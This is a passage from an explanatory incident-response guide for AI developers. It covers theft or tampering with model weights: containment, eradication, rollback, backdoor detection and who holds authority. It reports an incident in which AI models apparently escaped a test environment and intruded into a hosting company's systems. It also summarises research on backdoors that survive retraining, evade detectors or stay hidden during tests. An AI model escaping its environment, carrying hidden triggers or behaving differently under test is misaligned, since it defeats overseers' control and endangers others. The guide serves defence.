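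California and the EU have different rules on which incidents must be reported, as a recent case that didn't centre on stolen weights shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the intrusion did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), the intrusion was reportable under the EU's AI Act and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but future incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Ziosi (2026, *Trust but Verify*) also argues that the state will need to ensure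 that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

Delaying a declaration doesn't necessarily postpone these deadlines, because under the European and New York rules they can run from when a company has good reason to suspect an incident. The team should therefore record when it learned each important fact, as well as when it declared a compromise. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer can send the AI Office an incomplete first report, noting what is missing, and then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

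## What do containment and eradication mean when a stolen copy cannot be recalled?

Once a developer has declared a weight compromise, it has to deal with both the attacker's access to its systems and any copy of the weights the attacker has already taken. Responders can end the access by closing accounts, blocking connections and rebuilding machines, but these steps don't affect a readable copy on someone else's hardware.

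General playbooks usually merge the two problems, and NIST has so far done the same for AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile says that containment is more important for incidents started by AI, because they can move faster than people, but that "the methods of containing these incidents remain the same". It gives eradication the lowest of three priorities and notes that standard practices apply. NIST hasn't settled the matter, since a slide in its workshop presentation *AI Incident Response* includes the question "Are the resultant incidents any different?"

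For weight theft, the draft's view applies fairly well to the attacker's access but not at all to the stolen copy. The incident lead should therefore report on the two separately. A manager told only that the incident is "contained" may not realise that the team has locked out the intruder but the model is already running in another country.

### Containment actions in order of disruption

Nelson and colleagues note that responders may choose containment actions more easily and quickly if they have criteria in advance. The table gives illustrative criteria for a training environment, based on how such systems work and not on a published standard. It starts with the least disruptive action. The developer should also decide beforehand who may order each action.

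| Action | What it stops | What it costs | Evidence it may destroy | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | New logins and jobs under that name | One person's or program's work | Little, unless the system also deletes the account's files | Yes, in minutes |
| Isolate a node (one machine) | Whatever the intruder is sending or controlling through it | That machine's work, and perhaps the training run it belongs to | Memory, if the scheduler restarts the machine | Yes, usually within hours |
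| Block egress from weight storage | Transfers from the storage to outside networks | Off-site backups, deliveries to partners | The chance to see where the rest of the data would have gone | Yes, in minutes |
| Revoke decryption keys | New decryption of stored weights | Jobs and servers that need to load a model fail | Memory of jobs that crash | Yes, if the team disables the keys; no, if it destroys them |
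| Freeze all reads of weights | Further copying from storage by anyone | Research, evaluation and new inference servers stop | Signs of what the intruder would have read next | Yes, though many jobs have to restart |
| Pause training | New checkpoints, and any intruder's code inside the training job | About $480,000 a day for 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour | Accelerator memory and containers | Yes, with the loss of work since the last checkpoint |
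| Disconnect the cluster | Remote access and all network transfers out | Nearly all work, and possibly the public service | Logs that can no longer reach the log servers | Yes, but restarting could take days |

When data may be leaving, the team should block egress before dealing with accounts and machines, even though this disrupts more people than suspending an account. Blocking egress stops the loss directly. Suspending an account may not stop a transfer, because a job that has already started can continue and a temporary credential may work until it expires. If the account belongs to an AI agent, other instances of the agent may have the same access through other accounts.

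Speed matters more here than in most incidents. *AI Model Theft*, an unofficial playbook on GitHub, allows 15 minutes for immediate containment actions. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 112 gigabytes, or 70 per cent of a compressed copy of Model R, the imaginary model in the sample register. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the full 160-gigabyte copy in about two minutes. A developer with fast connections therefore needs software that automatically blocks large unexplained transfers, or a permanent limit on transfer speed.

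An egress block also has to cover more than the machines that store the weights, because an intruder could copy the weights to another machine inside the network and send them from there. The block should include data transfer nodes, the machines that move large files in and out of a data centre. Training across several sites makes this harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes how Microsoft links distant data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Cutting those links would halt the run, but leaving them open could let an intruder send the weights out through another site. The team can keep the links open if it blocks outside connections at every site.

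Revoking a key is the only action in the table that might affect a copy that has already been stolen. If the thief took encrypted files and planned to use a stolen account to have the key service decrypt them later, disabling the key could leave the thief with unreadable data. It does nothing if the thief already has the key or copied the weights from a machine that had decrypted them. The team should disable keys rather than destroy them, because the developer's own copies may depend on them.

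Pausing training is expensive and seldom stops a theft, since an intruder can read old checkpoints from storage whether or not the training job is running. A pause makes sense if the intruder's code may be inside the job, or if each new checkpoint would let the intruder steal a more capable model. A last checkpoint saved before the pause adds another copy to storage that the intruder may still be able to read, so the team should freeze reads before saving it.

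The cost of an interruption depends partly on the training software. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a run that takes several weeks. Developers already limit this damage with methods such as dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost. The same method would let responders isolate a suspicious node without stopping the whole run. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most an hour's work, worth $20,000 at the prices in the table. Most of the cost of a long pause comes from idle accelerators.

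### Evidence and the order of actions

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, but this is risky while weights may be leaving. Copying a machine's two terabytes of memory over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes. At the same speed, a thief could send all 1.6 terabytes of Model R, uncompressed, in 21 minutes. Blocking egress leaves the machine's memory intact, so the team can block egress first and copy the memory afterwards.

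Automatic containment can also destroy evidence. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting software take some actions automatically, such as halting an infected container. In a training environment, the scheduler may delete a halted container and give the machine to another job within seconds. The software should instead suspend the container's processes, cut its network connections and stop the scheduler from reusing the machine. Responders should take the same precautions when they isolate a node by hand, because the cluster may treat the node as faulty and restart it.

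Disconnecting the whole cluster cuts off remote investigators as well as the intruder. Machines also need enough local storage to keep recording logs until they can reach the log servers again, and some malware erases itself when it loses its connection. These are reasons to save full disconnection for cases where the team can't tell which machines the intruder controls or can't trust the narrower blocks.

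Each containment measure needs a planned end. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a measure will last. Their examples range from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. A complete egress block might last an afternoon, until the team has drawn up a short list of approved destinations. That list could then stay in force. Without a planned end, staff who need to move data may find ways around the block, and their transfers would be hard to tell from the intruder's.

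### Watching the intruder or cutting them off

Responders don't always want to remove an intruder immediately. Nelson and colleagues recommend balancing the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further, and note that watching may delay a return to normal operations. But stealing weights usually doesn't disrupt normal operations, so a team that applied this test literally would find little reason to hurry. It should instead weigh what it could learn by watching against what the intruder could take in the meantime.

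Defenders often have good reason to watch an intruder before shutting them out. An intruder who controls three accounts and loses one knows that someone has noticed. They may delete their traces, stay quiet for months and return through the other two. A day of observation might reveal all three accounts, and would do little harm if the intruder had not yet found anything valuable.

The case for watching an intruder before cutting off access is much weaker if weights may be being transferred out. The team rarely knows how much was taken before the first alert, so it can't tell whether it has ten minutes to stop the transfer or is already too late. It may later learn from logs much of what it would have learned by watching, but it can't recall stolen weights. Cutting off access is still useful when one model has certainly been stolen, because the intruder may be collecting the code or waiting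 for a better checkpoint.

Watching the intruder makes more sense once the weights are out of reach, such as after the team has blocked egress at every site and frozen reads. But the intruder will notice when transfers fail. The team could make the block look like a fault by slowing the connection instead of cutting it. At one megabit per second, the intruder would get only about 7 per cent of a compressed Model R in a day. That could give investigators a day, but a few hours at that speed would be enough to send a large amount of source code, along with passwords and notes on how to train the model.

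The team can also monitor attackers by redirecting them to an isolated system called a sandbox, as Nelson and colleagues describe. For weights, the sandbox could hold fake checkpoints with convincing names and sizes. Attackers would waste time copying the fakes, and the team could see which tools and destinations the attackers used.

A decoy can also send a signal when someone opens it. Many model files use Pickle, a Python format that can run code when a file is loaded. Researchers at NVIDIA used this weakness to make a canary, a model file that works as usual but silently sends an alert when loaded. They suggest that the alert could trigger an incident response playbook. It might also reveal something about the network used by whoever opened the file. A careful thief could avoid detection by opening the file on a computer with no internet connection or by extracting the weights without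 running the code.

Nelson and colleagues say the response team should discuss a sandbox with the legal department first. They warn that a deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems. The lawyers must also consider how it would look if the developer knew about an intruder, chose to wait and then lost the model. The team should decide at the start what would end the observation. Reasonable limits include any attempt to reach the real weights, any login from an account the team hadn't known about, and a fixed number of hours.

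A developer can spend more time observing an intruder if the intruder has reached only an office network with no route to the weights, or if the model at risk is no better than freely available ones. In both cases, the usual advice on balancing observation and recovery works well enough.

### Eradication in a training environment

After containment, the team has to remove everything that could let the intruder back in. The methods are ordinary, as NIST's draft profile suggests, but a training environment has some unusual hiding places.

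Service accounts let programs read storage or start jobs without a person logging in. Their passwords may stay the same for years because changing one can break jobs across the cluster. An intruder with a service account can schedule a weekly job that creates a new login. The team should delete recurring jobs unless a named owner confirms that they are needed, and replace the credentials of every service account that could reach the weights.

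Most jobs start from an image, a template containing the software the job needs. If the intruder has altered an image, each new job that uses it will run their code, which could read new credentials as soon as the team issues them. The team may then have to change the credentials again. To avoid this, it should first rebuild the images from trusted source files on a clean machine, then change the credentials as each machine restarts from a clean image.

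Shared libraries can undermine this plan, because a rebuilt image may include compromised software. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. In December 2022, attackers got an experimental version of PyTorch to install a malicious package called torchtriton. A team that rebuilt its images with the newest packages that week could have reinstalled the malware. It is safer to use fixed versions from before the intrusion and compare their hashes with a trusted record, unless an old version contains the flaw the intruder exploited.

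Research code is harder to clean. A laboratory may have thousands of scripts that researchers wrote quickly, shared informally and never reviewed, and malicious lines in one could be difficult to spot. Deleting all the code would destroy years of work. The laboratory can instead restore each project to its last version before the intrusion and review the changes made since. Unreviewed code can run on machines without access to the weights.

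Model files saved in Pickle format can also carry malicious code. An intruder could leave the weights unchanged but add instructions that run whenever someone loads the checkpoint. The team might wipe a machine, reinstall its software and then reinfect it by loading the model. Saving the weights in a format that holds only numbers removes this risk, and the team should convert them on an isolated machine. Detecting and replacing altered weights is part of recovery.

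All these steps are easier if investigators know when the intrusion began. An intruder may have been inside for months, so a version from last week may not be clean. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends that playbooks for incidents such as weight theft allow for long recovery times and long dwell times (how long an attacker spends in a system). If the team can't establish a start date, it should choose a clean version from before the earliest suspicious event and accept losing some later work.

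### When to replace the hardware

Firmware is software built into hardware components, and it runs beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centres because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Kral's usual method of eradication, wiping each disk and restoring a clean image, would leave the malicious firmware in place.

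One likely target is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart, monitor and update a server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so normal security software may not detect its activity. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several weaknesses in these controllers, including some that let an attacker take full remote control and move from the controller to the server. If an intruder reaches the network that connects the controllers, responders might be unable to trust any server on it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as one of the most sensitive in the data centre, isolating it and strengthening access controls.

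Nelson and colleagues say that eradicating a highly sophisticated attacker may require replacing the hardware of all compromised systems if investigators haven't uncovered the full scope of the attacker's tactics. If an AI developer had to replace 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, it would spend $300 million, almost four times RAND's estimate of the cost of training GPT-4. The developer might also wait months for delivery.

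The team can try cheaper measures before replacing all the hardware. It can rewrite firmware using equipment connected directly to the chip, or replace the motherboard and keep the accelerators if it can verify them separately. Some machines have a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs. Guo and Tomlinson describe this as effective against firmware attacks. The team could use machines that remain in doubt for work that doesn't involve valuable weights. New hardware isn't guaranteed to be secure either. Guo and Tomlinson warn that high demand has left the supply chain for AI hardware poorly secured.

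Full replacement is easiest to justify for a small group of machines that hold the most dangerous models, especially if the intruder controlled the management network and investigators can't explain everything the intruder did there. A developer that rents its servers can return them instead, but it should tell the provider what happened so that the next customer doesn't get servers that may still be compromised.

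CoSAI recommends testing eradication by hiring people to attack the system and by trying to repeat the original attack. If the original attack no longer works, that is good evidence that the team has closed that entry point. It is much weaker evidence about entry points that investigators never found, so the team has to keep monitoring closely.

### What a developer can do about a copy already taken

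Even perfect eradication protects only the weights the developer still holds. A developer can withdraw a hosted model with one decision. Vlcek's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* describes how Anthropic cut off every customer worldwide from two models on the evening of 12 June 2026, after a directive from the US government. The cutoff would not have stopped anyone with a stolen copy from using it.

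The developer can start by working out what the thief can do. It needs to know which checkpoint the thief has, whether the copy is complete and readable, and whether the thief also took the code. A small transfer may still be a complete copy, because a thief can compress weights more heavily than a company that has to run the compressed version efficiently. Lack of hardware is unlikely to delay the thief for long. At 4 bits per weight, Model R takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators.

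Researchers can then remove the safeguards from the developer's own copy in a secure environment and test what the model will do. Earlier safety tests provide a starting point. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result would be much more worrying if the thief could remove the safeguards. The tests may still miss something, because Bengio and colleagues also found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and the thief could improve the model later. The assessment is useful mainly for deciding whom to warn and how urgently, since it doesn't limit what the thief can do.

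Warnings can help most when they are specific. If a warning lists the internet addresses and tools the intruder used, other AI developers can search their logs for them and may find the same intruder before losing their own weights. Nelson and colleagues argue that sharing ways to detect attacks raises attackers' costs, because they have to buy or develop new methods. This protects other models but does nothing about the one already stolen.

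It is much harder to warn the people whom the thief might use the model to harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to look for them in widely used programs and report any it finds to the maintainers. Each fix leaves the thief one fewer flaw to exploit, though users still have to install the updates. If the model could help with biological weapons, the government and companies that make DNA to order could check suspicious requests more carefully. Most people could not act on a public warning that a dangerous model has been stolen, and the warning could attract buyers.

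Finally, the developer can watch for signs that someone is using the copy. This is far harder than looking for distillation, because the developer's service doesn't record requests to a stolen copy.

The developer can search model-hosting sites and criminal markets, and ask cloud companies to report files with matching hashes. It could also query suspicious AI services to see whether their answers resemble its model's, although a model distilled from it may give similar answers too. A canary would help only if the developer had put one in the stolen file and the thief loaded that file carelessly. Canaries are better suited to decoys, because putting executable code in real model files creates a security risk.

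These searches are most likely to find a thief who sells the model, publishes it or offers it as a service. The developer could then give the police a lead or ask a host to remove the model. A government that used the model privately might leave no visible trace, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nobody is using it. The searches are most useful while the model is still better than free alternatives.

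## When is recovery complete, and what should be learned?

Once the intruder is out, a developer has to decide when to resume training, who may use the weights again and when the incident is over. NIST's advice on recovery and improvement, like the last two SANS steps, works well if someone has altered the weights. After a theft, it helps with the developer's own systems but not with the stolen copy.

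### What NIST's recovery items restore

In NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 (Nelson et al.), the category for carrying out a recovery plan aims to ensure the "operational availability" of affected systems and services. Two of its six outcomes concern integrity. Under these, organisations check backups for signs of compromise or corruption before using them, and check restored systems before putting them into production. The other four cover starting the plan, choosing what to restore, returning services to normal in the right order and declaring recovery complete. None of the six concerns confidentiality, and the only recovery item that mentions a data breach is about public announcements.

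A developer could meet nearly all of these outcomes within days of a theft, because the model files are intact and the service never stopped. After a loss of confidentiality, recovery can still mean protecting the remaining copies and future checkpoints. The developer can do this by changing keys, allowing fewer readers and accounting for every copy in its register.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that public updates explain how the organisation is recovering and how it will prevent a recurrence. After a theft of weights, an update should also state that someone else may still have the model. Otherwise, readers could take "we have recovered" to mean that the organisation got the model back.

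### Finding the last good checkpoint

The usual idea of recovery fits altered weights much better. The team first hashes every stored checkpoint and compares the results with a copy of the register that the intruder could not reach. The comparison should include the other training state saved with the weights, since a run resumes from that too.

Sabotage can change a checkpoint's hash, but so can a failing disk or a change of file format. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the software recorded the hash. If an intruder had altered the training code or data, the job would have saved a bad checkpoint and registered its hash as usual. Later checkpoints from the same run may also carry the alteration, because each one builds on the weights before it. The last good checkpoint is therefore the newest one that has a matching hash and predates the earliest possible tampering.

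Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 6 hours, and investigators date the tampering to 40 hours ago. The team must return to a checkpoint between 40 and 46 hours old and repeat all the training since. If the run has continued until now on 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, this will cost between $800,000 and $920,000. Saving a checkpoint every hour would reduce the maximum cost only to $820,000, while detecting the tampering a day earlier would reduce it to $440,000.

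Recovery costs more when the date of the tampering is uncertain. If investigators know only that it happened between 40 and 100 hours ago, the team may have to go back 106 hours, at a cost of $2.1 million. Deleting old checkpoints leaves thieves fewer copies to steal, but it can also make recovery more expensive. A developer that kept only one checkpoint a week might have to go back 208 hours even if it knew the tampering happened 40 hours ago. It could reduce this risk by, for instance, keeping every checkpoint for two weeks before deleting most of them.

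### Rollback or retraining

The right remedy depends on what the intruder changed and whether a clean version exists.

| What the team finds | How to recover |
|---|---|
| One stored copy has the wrong hash, and nobody has used it | Replace it with a copy that matches the register |
| A training run continued from an altered checkpoint | Return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the training |
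| Someone altered the training data or code on a known date | Correct the data or code, then return to a checkpoint from before the run first used it |
| The intruder may have been inside since before the first checkpoint, or there are no trustworthy hashes | Train again from the start, or limit the model to work where a hidden trigger could do little harm |

Retraining from scratch is a last resort. RAND's estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 is about 85 times the highest rollback cost in the first example. A developer with no clean checkpoint may be tempted to keep the altered model and train it further to try to remove the problem.

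Relying on further training to remove a backdoor is unlikely to be safe. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues showing that backdoors can survive further training on examples and on human feedback. They can even survive training on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, and this training may teach the model to hide its trigger.

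Editing the weights directly may not work either. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found traces of a trigger in the early layers of a small language model. After all the weights examined there were restored to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

### Why tests can't rule out a backdoor

The team should test any restored model before using it. CoSAI recommends tests of robustness and bias, with minimum standards for performance and fairness. These tests would probably catch a faulty restoration or crude sabotage, but they are poor at finding a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

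Trying every possible trigger is impractical. One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Testing every four-token phrase at 1,000 a second would take about 185 million years. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a trigger may also depend on a date, a language, several turns of conversation or permission to use a certain tool.

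*SilentCall* (2026) studied AI agents with a backdoor that made them secretly use tools, with the date as the trigger. Standard benchmarks missed the backdoor because they average over ordinary use. The study recommends varying the model's context, its tools and the randomness of its answers during testing, and testing more intensively wherever its behaviour starts to change. This should improve the chance of finding a trigger, but the evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, with a single trigger and a single harmful action.

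Researchers can also look for backdoors in the weights. Khilar's method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token. Further training tends to amplify some tokens even in clean models, so the method compares each score with the scores from about five clean models trained from the same base and reports the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger". This required neither running the suspect model nor prior knowledge that it had a backdoor.

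The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models. But it failed on all eight models that the attacker trained to evade it, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion weights, and the imaginary Model R has 800 billion. According to Khilar, the best existing method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, so a team that relied on it would have passed the other five.

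*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead trains a reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless text. The reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so inputs on which the two models differ may be close to the trigger. The study reports that an attacker who knows about this method can't evade it without weakening the backdoor. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, though attackers may find other ways to evade the method.

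For some networks, even someone with all the finished weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether there is a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights statistically almost the same as those of an honestly trained network. If the first layer reduces n input numbers to m, the detectable difference shrinks roughly with the square root of m/n.

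The proof requires a fixed, random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences, so it doesn't cover ordinary language models. It also concerns a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner make large changes to an input with almost no effect on the output.

A hash would still reveal such a backdoor if an intruder added it to a saved file, because the file would change. It would not help if the intruder controlled the random numbers at the start of training, because there would never have been a clean version to compare. A checkpoint's history is therefore better evidence than its test results. A developer that has a checkpoint from before the intrusion should use it, even if the suspect model passes every test.

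### Resuming training and restoring access

Nelson and colleagues recommend having criteria for when to begin recovery and taking into account the disruption it may cause. For a training environment, a developer could require all of these before it resumes a run:

- The team has closed the route the intruder used, or moved the run to machines the intruder could not have reached
- The starting checkpoint predates the earliest suspicious event and has a matching hash
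- The code, data and software images predate the intrusion, or someone has reviewed the later changes
- New checkpoints go to storage with new keys and credentials
- A staged theft sets off the alarms, and the egress block stops it

If the thief stole the weights without tampering, the old checkpoint is safe to use. The main danger is that the resumed run will produce a better model for the same thief to steal, so the developer should not skip the staged theft to restart training sooner.

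A clean checkpoint can also run in an unsafe environment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a correct hash doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the documents a model retrieves, its startup files or its tool descriptions. The team needs to check these before customers or staff use the model again.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with approvals and extra monitoring. For weights, access could return first to training jobs and inference servers, because their normal behaviour is easy to describe, then to a few named engineers and later to other researchers. People should reapply for access, because the old list may include accounts the intruder created or people who no longer need access.

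AI agents should regain access last, since one agent can read a great deal without anyone watching. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly call on developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. This precaution is just as useful after an outside attack.

### Two closures

When model weights are stolen, the developer should close the intrusion separately from the risk posed by the stolen copy. It can close the intrusion once its own systems are secure, but should keep the copy on record as an open risk. If a single incident covered both and stayed open until nobody could misuse the copy, the response team might never disband, and emergency restrictions could last until staff found ways around them. Closing that incident when the systems were working again would leave nobody responsible for the copy if it appeared on a criminal market a year later.

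The developer could close the intrusion when the following are true:

- The team has watched the restored systems for an agreed period, such as 90 days, without signs of the intruder
- Every copy in the register has a matching hash and a current list of readers
- Investigators have recorded which checkpoints the intruder read, altered or sent out, and what they could not establish
- Each emergency restriction has either ended or become permanent
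- The company has made the required notifications and finished its report on the incident
- Any copy that may be outside has an entry in the company's risk register, with an owner

The last item uses a risk register, which most large companies already have. The register lists each risk, the person responsible for it and what they are doing about it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, explains how registers for technology risks can feed into a profile of the organisation's overall risks. Senior leaders would then see the risk from the stolen model alongside the company's financial and legal risks. The entry below is for Model R.

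| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone may hold step 480,000 of Model R, from before refusal training |
| Evidence | An intruder read all 64 files, and 200 gigabytes left the network that night |
| Owner | A named senior manager, with a deputy |
| Current measures | Searches for the copy, contact with police, reports of software flaws the model can find |
| Routine review | Every three months |
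| Reasons for an early review | The copy appears, tests reveal a new dangerous ability, or police identify the thief |
| Condition for closing | Free models match Model R in every dangerous ability |

Managers can end up renewing entries in a risk register without reading them. Scheduled reviews make this less likely only if the entry's owner has to answer a specific question each time, such as what the thief could do with the stolen model today that they could not do with a freely available one. That advantage may shrink quickly as free models catch up, but it could also grow if new software makes the stolen model more capable.

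Nelson and colleagues list four responses to a risk: accepting, mitigating, transferring or avoiding it. After a theft, the developer can no longer avoid the risk from the stolen copy. Insurance might transfer some of the company's financial loss but would not protect people the thief attacks with the model. Searches and warnings can mitigate the harm a little. The developer has to accept the rest, although much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. This is a good reason to tell the government about the remaining risk, even after filing the reports the law requires.

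### What the lessons should change

CoSAI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, focusing on weaknesses in the system rather than blame. A weight theft may never be fully resolved because a stolen copy may still exist, so the team should count from the date it closes the intrusion instead. If it monitors its systems for 90 days before closing the intrusion, it should also hold an earlier meeting, while people still remember what they did.

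The review should produce a timeline and compare the response with its targets. For a theft, the most useful measurements are the time from the first unauthorised read to the first alert, and from that alert to the egress block. CoSAI also asks reviewers to decide whether the cause was a design flaw, a misconfigured control, a failure in daily operations or a new kind of attack. A company that lost a model through a forgotten backup, for example, needs better searches for stray copies.

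After any theft of weights, the developer should update its threat model, its account of who might attack, how, and what they already know. The intruder may have learned the layout of the network, the names of staff with access and how the alarms work. Someone with the weights can also study the model for as long as they like to find prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try them on the public service. The team that protects the service should therefore take part in the review, even though the service never failed.

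The company also has to decide how secure it must be before it trains a stronger model. If the thief was less capable than the attackers the company claimed it could stop, the company was less secure than it thought. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a developer could reach the third of RAND's five security levels in about a year and the fourth in two to three years with private investment. The fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable governments, would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies.

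These are long delays in an industry where a year can erase a company's lead. A developer could reasonably object that if it waits, a competitor with no better security will train the stronger model instead. But training it behind the same defences could let the same thief steal it and benefit without paying for the training. A compromise is to let research continue on models no more capable than the stolen one, and to hold back anything stronger until an outside team has tried and failed to repeat the theft. The team's failure would be weak evidence of better security unless the team were as skilled as the real thief.

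The developer should also revise release plans that assumed the weights were secret. It may have relied on filters to make the model safe to offer, and these don't apply to a stolen copy. It should still keep the filters on its own service, because most people who would misuse the model don't have a copy. It may also have planned to give defenders early access so they could fix software flaws before others could use the model to find them. After a theft, it has more reason to give trusted defenders that access sooner.

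### Sharing lessons with other developers

An attack that worked against one AI developer may work against another, especially if they use the same cloud provider or software. *AI Security Priorities* argues that existing channels don't reliably pass on information about AI-specific incidents, so a problem one company has found can remain unknown to others until it happens again. Sharing information quickly is important because models and the ways companies use them change so fast that a warning may be out of date within months.

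*AI Security Priorities* lists antitrust law, liability and contracts as legal barriers to sharing. Lawyers may worry that regular talks between competitors will look like collusion, or that a frank account of a mistake will help someone sue the company. A contract with a cloud provider may also bar the developer from describing the provider's role in an incident. Competition discourages sharing too, since customers and investors might leave a company that admits it lost a model.

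No institution is fully suited to the job, either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helps some of the leading AI companies coordinate, but *AI Security Priorities* finds gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its arrangements for sharing operational information. The paper suggests a dedicated Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI, like those in finance, energy and healthcare. Such a center could set rules on who sees each report, offer a route to government and push for legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

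A centre for sharing incident reports among AI developers would face two problems that are less serious in larger industries. Removing a company's name from a report would give little protection, because so few companies train the most capable models that the others could guess which one it was. The centre would also hold a list of every company's weaknesses, making it an attractive target for anyone who wanted to steal weights. It could limit both problems by sharing the attacker's methods quickly and leaving details of the stolen model with the company that lost it.

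NIST's planned work on AI includes sharing information about incidents, but developers don't need to wait for a central body. Nelson and colleagues describe incident handlers at partner organisations exchanging technical details and pooling resources, with neither side having authority over the other. Two developers could agree in advance on which facts they will exchange, how soon and with whom. Their lawyers could approve a short form covering how the intruder got in, which accounts and tools the intruder used, and which supplier was involved. A security team could then send the form on the day it discovers a theft.

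## Who should have the authority to decide what?

A playbook for weight compromise has to assign decision rights in advance, giving specific people the authority to order particular actions without further approval. Otherwise, an analyst who wants to cut a connection at three in the morning, or a security team that wants to warn other developers on the day of a theft, must first find someone who can approve it. That search could take longer than the theft.

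### Authority in the general frameworks

Nelson and colleagues give eight examples of roles in incident response: leaders, incident handlers, technology staff, lawyers, public affairs staff, human resources, physical security and asset owners. They mention decision-making authority only for leaders, whose authority may cover high-impact actions such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. Asset owners, who in an AI company would include the head of a training run, can advise on priorities and should receive regular updates, but Nelson and colleagues don't give them a veto.

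NIST lets each organisation decide in its written policy who has powers such as shutting down equipment. Everyone with a role in the response should have enough authority to perform it. A developer breaks this rule if it tells analysts to stop data theft but lets only a vice-president block outgoing traffic. NIST only suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident. After a weight compromise, the developer should always appoint one, because security, research and legal staff may want different things.

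CoSAI is more specific and provides a sample responsibility matrix, in which the accountable person has the final say and the responsible person does the work. The table rearranges this matrix and calls CoSAI's "incident commander" the "incident lead".

| Activity | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident lead | AI engineers | Nobody | Legal, communications |
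| Investigate | AI engineers | AI engineers | Incident lead | Legal, communications |
| Take a model offline | Incident lead | AI engineers | Legal | Communications |
| Communicate with outsiders | Legal | Communications | Incident lead | AI engineers |
| Write the final report | Incident lead | AI engineers | Legal, communications | Nobody |

The arrangement for taking a model offline is sensible, because the engineer who stops the servers shouldn't also have to weigh the effect on customers. The investigation row suits a weight theft less well, because some AI engineers can read the weights and could be suspects, and most of the evidence is in storage and network logs that security analysts understand better. The matrix has no column for those analysts or for senior managers, and it names no deputy in case the incident lead is asleep. CoSAI does tell companies to adapt the matrix.

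A second CoSAI matrix, which covers the upkeep of playbooks, makes product managers accountable for a playbook's severity, impact and priority ratings. Product managers are a poor choice for a playbook on weight theft, because theft usually leaves the product working normally. The security and safety teams should set those ratings instead.

### The people an AI developer adds

The research lead for a training run knows how much a pause would disrupt the run, when the software last saved a checkpoint and whether an odd-looking job is somebody's experiment. The incident lead should consult the research lead whenever there is time. But the research lead's reputation, and perhaps bonus, depends on finishing the run, so the playbook shouldn't require the research lead's consent to a pause.

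Weight keepers are the staff who run the model store, the register of copies and the key service. They may be the only people who know how to freeze access without breaking the public service. At least one of them has to be on call at all hours, with permission to act on the incident lead's order.

Safety staff judge what a thief could do with a stolen model, and they can do most of this work before an incident. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If an incident lead learned that someone had copied such a model, they could treat the loss as extremely serious without waiting for new tests.

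Cloud operators can disconnect machines that the developer's own staff can't reach. The developer's contract with the operator could let the operator isolate a machine immediately but require permission before restarting or wiping it.

The board of directors is too slow to direct containment. It should make the decisions that can wait a day or more, such as whether to train a stronger model after a theft. It also needs to be able to step in when the company's executives have a personal stake in the outcome.

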